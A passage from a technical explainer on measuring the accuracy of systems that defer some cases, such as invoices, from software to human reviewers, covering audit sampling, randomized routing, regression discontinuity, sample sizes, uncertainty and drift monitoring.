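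The audit's raw success rate equals R only if the audit samples the two streams in their true proportions. If it samples 100 invoices from each stream and finds 95 of the automated ones and 80 of the reviewed ones correct, the raw rate is 87.5%. With the desk's coverage of 70%, the weighted rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%.

Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when the machine makes few. If 1% of accepted amounts are wrong and the auditor misreads 2% of invoices, she will report an error rate of about 3%. A second auditor can correct most of this overestimate by rechecking every apparent error, which is quick because there are few. The errors that the first auditor missed are harder to find.

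### Testing a band before moving the threshold

Suppose the desk with easy, middling and hard invoices currently sends clerks only the 100 hard ones. Before routing the 300 middling invoices too, the company can send the clerks a random 100 of them as part of their ordinary work and then find the true amounts. The software's readings are already in the log, so the company can score both paths on the same invoices.

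| Result on the 100 sampled invoices | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Both right | 74 |
| Only the clerks right | 18 |
| Only the software right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 2 |

The clerks are right on 92 and the software on 80. By the band formula, routing the whole band would raise R by about 0.3 × 0.12, or 3.6 points. The 95% interval for the clerks' advantage runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the gain in R could be from 0.8 to 6.4 points. The company can be fairly confident that more review would raise R, but not that the gain would justify the wages.

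The opposite change, from review to automation, is easier to test because the clerks have already handled the band and the software has already read it. Only the true amounts are missing.

A sample of this kind measures how well clerks perform under close to their present workload. During the test they review 200 invoices a month, but under the new rule they would review 400, most of them middling. To include the behaviour effect, the company has to apply the new rule in full to some randomly chosen clerks or weeks.

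### Randomizing the rule

A company can also permanently route a small random share of the cases just above the threshold to human review, which gives those cases a known, non-zero chance of being reviewed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that methods for correcting a biased sample usually assume that every case had some chance of entering it, and that this is rarely reasonable with selective labels. With an ordinary threshold, every case below it is reviewed and no case above it is.

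Each reviewed case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being routed. Suppose the desk routes all 100 hard invoices and a random 50 of the 300 middling ones. The clerks get 60 and 46 right, a raw review success of 71%. Each sampled middling invoice had a one-in-six chance of review, so it stands for six:

(60 + 6 × 46) / (100 + 6 × 50) = 336 / 400 = 84%

This is the review success that the company would get if it routed both groups and the clerks kept working in the same way. If only six middling invoices had gone to review, each would have represented 50, and one mistake would have moved the estimate by 12.5 points.

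Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, reject such randomization as impractical or unethical when the second decision-maker is a human expert. This objection is strong if randomization takes away a review the patient would otherwise have had, but much weaker if it only adds reviews. Near the threshold where R peaks, randomizing also reduces accuracy only slightly, whether it adds or removes reviews.

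### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Palomba and colleagues instead propose two ways to measure the effect of deferral without randomization. The first applies when the company has the machine's output for every case, including the deferred ones. The effect of deferral on the deferred cases is then human accuracy minus machine accuracy, or a_h − a_m in the earlier notation. Multiplying this difference by the share of cases deferred gives the system's gain over full automation, as before. The method requires the correct answers for the deferred cases, but no assumption about how accuracy varies with the score.

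The second method can be used when the machine's outputs on deferred cases are unavailable, for example because the owner won't show them to an outside auditor. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which economists and medical researchers apply when a cut-off decides who receives a treatment. People handle the cases just below the threshold and the machine handles those just above it, but the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike. The jump in the success rate at the threshold therefore estimates q(τ) − p(τ), people's advantage over the machine at that score.

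The main assumption, continuity, is that neither human nor machine accuracy would jump at the threshold if the same decision-maker handled cases on both sides. Palomba and colleagues note that this could fail if experts try harder on deferred cases. They also assume that the result for one case doesn't depend on where the system sends the others. The galaxy experiment suggests that this assumption can be false, since people judged the same images differently when the other images in the pile changed.

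They tested both methods on seven deferral systems and five datasets: 50,000 simulated cases, 10,000 everyday pictures, 10,000 galaxy images, 25,000 tweets and 4,400 chest X-rays. They used a fifth of each dataset for testing. The human answers were simulated or came from existing annotations, so the experiments show how well the methods work when the routing rule cannot affect those answers.

With the first method, the benefit per deferred case generally grew as the systems deferred fewer cases. For the best system on the tweets, it rose from about 3 points when people handled everything to about 30 when they handled a tenth. The benefit per deferred case is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. On the simulated data, one system gained about 40 points per deferred case at both 50% and 90% coverage, but its overall accuracy was 89.2% at 50% coverage and 73.2% at 90%.

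Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for the galaxies, which seems too strong. When one system deferred a fifth of the images, overall accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.6%, an average gain of about 7 points on the deferred images. This result missed a very strict significance threshold that corrects for 665 tests, so the question remains open. In the X-ray collection, they found a significant benefit for male patients but not for female patients. There were fewer than 900 test images in total, so these results don't establish that the benefit differed between the sexes.

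The second method worked well on the simulated data. For the best system, the estimated human advantage at the threshold was −36 points at 20% coverage and +49 points at 60%, and overall accuracy peaked in between, at 40%. On the real collections, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One exception was an advantage of 35 points on tweets at 90% coverage. However, the system's published accuracies imply an average human advantage of about 15 points on the tweets between 80% and 90% coverage, and about 30 on the remaining tenth. If the advantage changes steadily with the score, it should lie between those values at the threshold, so 35 is probably too high, as estimates that stand out from many noisy ones often are.

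Continuity can't be proved, but some tests can cast doubt on it. Researchers can look for jumps at false thresholds, where there should be none, or check whether unusually many cases lie on one side of the real threshold. The galaxy results failed both tests at most thresholds because most of the scores were bunched around one value. An AI agent that states only five confidence values would cause the same problem, because almost no cases would fall just on either side of a threshold.

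Even a perfect estimate applies only at the threshold. In the earlier example with human success 0.8 + 0.2s and machine success 0.5 + 0.5s, a company with 69% coverage would find that people were 21 points better at the threshold. It would not learn that they were 30 points better at the lowest scores and no better at the highest. The company could therefore work out which way to move the threshold, but not how far. Palomba and colleagues suggest that, given further assumptions about how accuracy varies, data from several thresholds could be used to estimate the difference at scores between them.

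### Separating composition from behaviour

Once a company has human results for the same kinds of case under two rules, it can split a change in review success into its two parts. Suppose the desk tested a sample of middling invoices under its old rule, as above, and then began routing them all. The table shows the clerks' results.

| Kind of invoice | Clerks right, old rule | Clerks right, new rule | Routed under the new rule |
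|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 92% (sample) | 88% | 300 |
| Hard | 60% | 56% | 100 |

Excluding the sample, review success was 60% under the old rule and is 80% under the new one. To find the behaviour effect, the company compares success under the two rules within each kind of invoice and averages the differences over the new mix. The clerks do four points worse on both kinds, so the behaviour effect is −4 points. To find the composition effect, the company applies the old success rates to the new mix, which gives 84%, and subtracts the old 60%, leaving +24 points. A manager who saw only the overall 20-point rise would probably credit the clerks with improving.

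With one month's data, however, the behaviour effect has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the decline could be due to chance. Ten times as many invoices would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

The accuracy of the split also depends on the grouping. If the middling invoices under the new rule were harder than those in the sample, some of the apparent behaviour effect would be due to composition. Using narrower bands of the routing score helps. The randomized comparison described earlier is better, and the company can run it by mixing invoices with known amounts into the clerks' ordinary work.

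### How many cases an audit needs

Lonkar stresses that an audit that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If a share e of the accepted amounts is wrong, the chance that 300 randomly drawn amounts are all correct is (1 − e)^300. This falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so after a clean audit of 300 the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases audited.

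Estimating a rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / d² cases. The table uses these two rules except in the second row, which uses the exact binomial limit.

| What the company wants to establish | Audited cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted error below 1%, if the audit finds no errors | about 300 |
| Accepted error below 1%, if the audit finds one error | about 470 |
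| Accepted error of about 1%, to within half a point | about 1,500 |
| Review success of about 80%, to within five points | about 250 |
| Review success of about 80%, to within two points | about 1,500 |

A clean audit is also hard to achieve. Software with a true error rate of 0.3% would still make at least one error in 300 cases about 59% of the time. At a desk that accepts 700 invoices a month, 1,500 audits would take more than two months even if the auditors checked every accepted invoice.

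An audit meant to estimate R should divide its sample between accepted and reviewed cases according to how much the results in each group vary, as well as the coverage. The variance of the estimate is c²·a·(1 − a)/n_a + (1 − c)²·a_h·(1 − a_h)/n_h, where n_a and n_h are the numbers of accepted and reviewed cases in the audit. For the desk with rates of 95% and 80%, the best division of 500 audits is about 280 accepted and 220 reviewed cases. Only 30% of invoices go to review, but reviewed cases take a larger share of the audit because their results vary more. This division estimates R to within about 2.4 points.

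### Choosing and testing the threshold

The clinical-audit test used half of the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Without a separate test, a company would overestimate how well its chosen threshold works. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true overall success rate of 85%, and each estimate has a standard error of two points. If the estimates were independent, the highest would average almost 89%. Estimates for neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but the chosen threshold still tends to look better than it is.

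Chatrath and colleagues also require a new test set if anyone changes the rule after seeing the test results. In a running system, the company can use next month's invoices, though it still has to audit them.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the overall rate

If a_h is measured, the margin of error for R should include the uncertainty in a_h. Suppose a company with 70% coverage finds a success rate of 95% in 300 audits of accepted cases and 80% in only 50 audits of reviewed cases. Treating the 80% as exact gives R a margin of 1.7 points. Including its uncertainty raises the margin to 3.7 points.

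If the company instead replaces a_h with a lower confidence bound, as Chatrath and colleagues suggest, it relies on two bounds. Either could be wrong, so it should use 97.5% bounds to keep the total risk at 5%. In this example, the lower bound on R is then 85.4%, compared with 87.4% from combining the two uncertainties directly.

The share of cases that go to review can also vary by chance. Suppose a test uses N cases and assumes a fixed value for a_h. An accepted case contributes 1 or 0 to the estimate of R, and a routed case contributes a_h. The variance of the estimate is

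[c·a·(1 − a) + c·(1 − c)·(a − a_h)²] / N

The first term comes from chance variation in the accepted results, and the second from chance variation in how many cases the rule accepts. Treating the routed share as fixed drops the second term. This made little difference in the clinical-audit test, but with 400 cases, 70% coverage, and success rates of 99% on accepted cases and 60% on reviewed cases, it would shrink the margin of error from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8.

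If the company also observes the result of every reviewed case, the variance gains a third term, (1 − c)·a_h·(1 − a_h)/N, and the total simplifies to R(1 − R)/N. When describing last month's performance, the company can omit the variation in coverage because it knows exactly how many invoices it accepted.

### Related cases

All these calculations assume independent cases. Lonkar points out that pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not be independent, and software that misreads a supplier's template can get all of that supplier's invoices wrong. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 300 audited invoices came from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 107 independent invoices. An audit that found no errors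 would then put an upper bound of roughly 2.8% on the error rate. Auditing one invoice from each of 300 suppliers would be far more informative for the same work.

The right grouping depends on what the company wants to claim. Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs of an agent on one task as new cases. Likewise, 1,000 reviews by three clerks give a good estimate for those three but a weak one for a new clerk.

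### Watching for drift

Both success rates can change after a careful measurement, for example when a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the software is updated or experienced clerks leave. The company can watch coverage and the distribution of scores every day at no cost. A sudden change in either is a warning, but stable values are only weak evidence that the success rates have held, because a new template that the software misreads with full confidence may barely affect coverage or the scores.

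A small random audit therefore has to continue as long as the system runs, and its size determines how quickly the company notices a problem. Suppose the accepted error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The company investigates whenever the number of errors in a month's audit exceeds a threshold, set so that it would be exceeded in only about 4% of months at the old rate.

| Audits per month | Errors that prompt an investigation | Chance of noticing the doubling in a given month |
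|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 38% |
| 200 | 16 or more | about 86% |

With 50 audits a month, the company would wait between two and three months on average, and in that time it would accept roughly 70 wrong amounts a month instead of 35.

Reviewed cases need the same ongoing checks, split by score band so that the company can tell a composition effect from a behaviour effect. More training may help with a behaviour effect, but it won't change which invoices the rule sends to the clerks.
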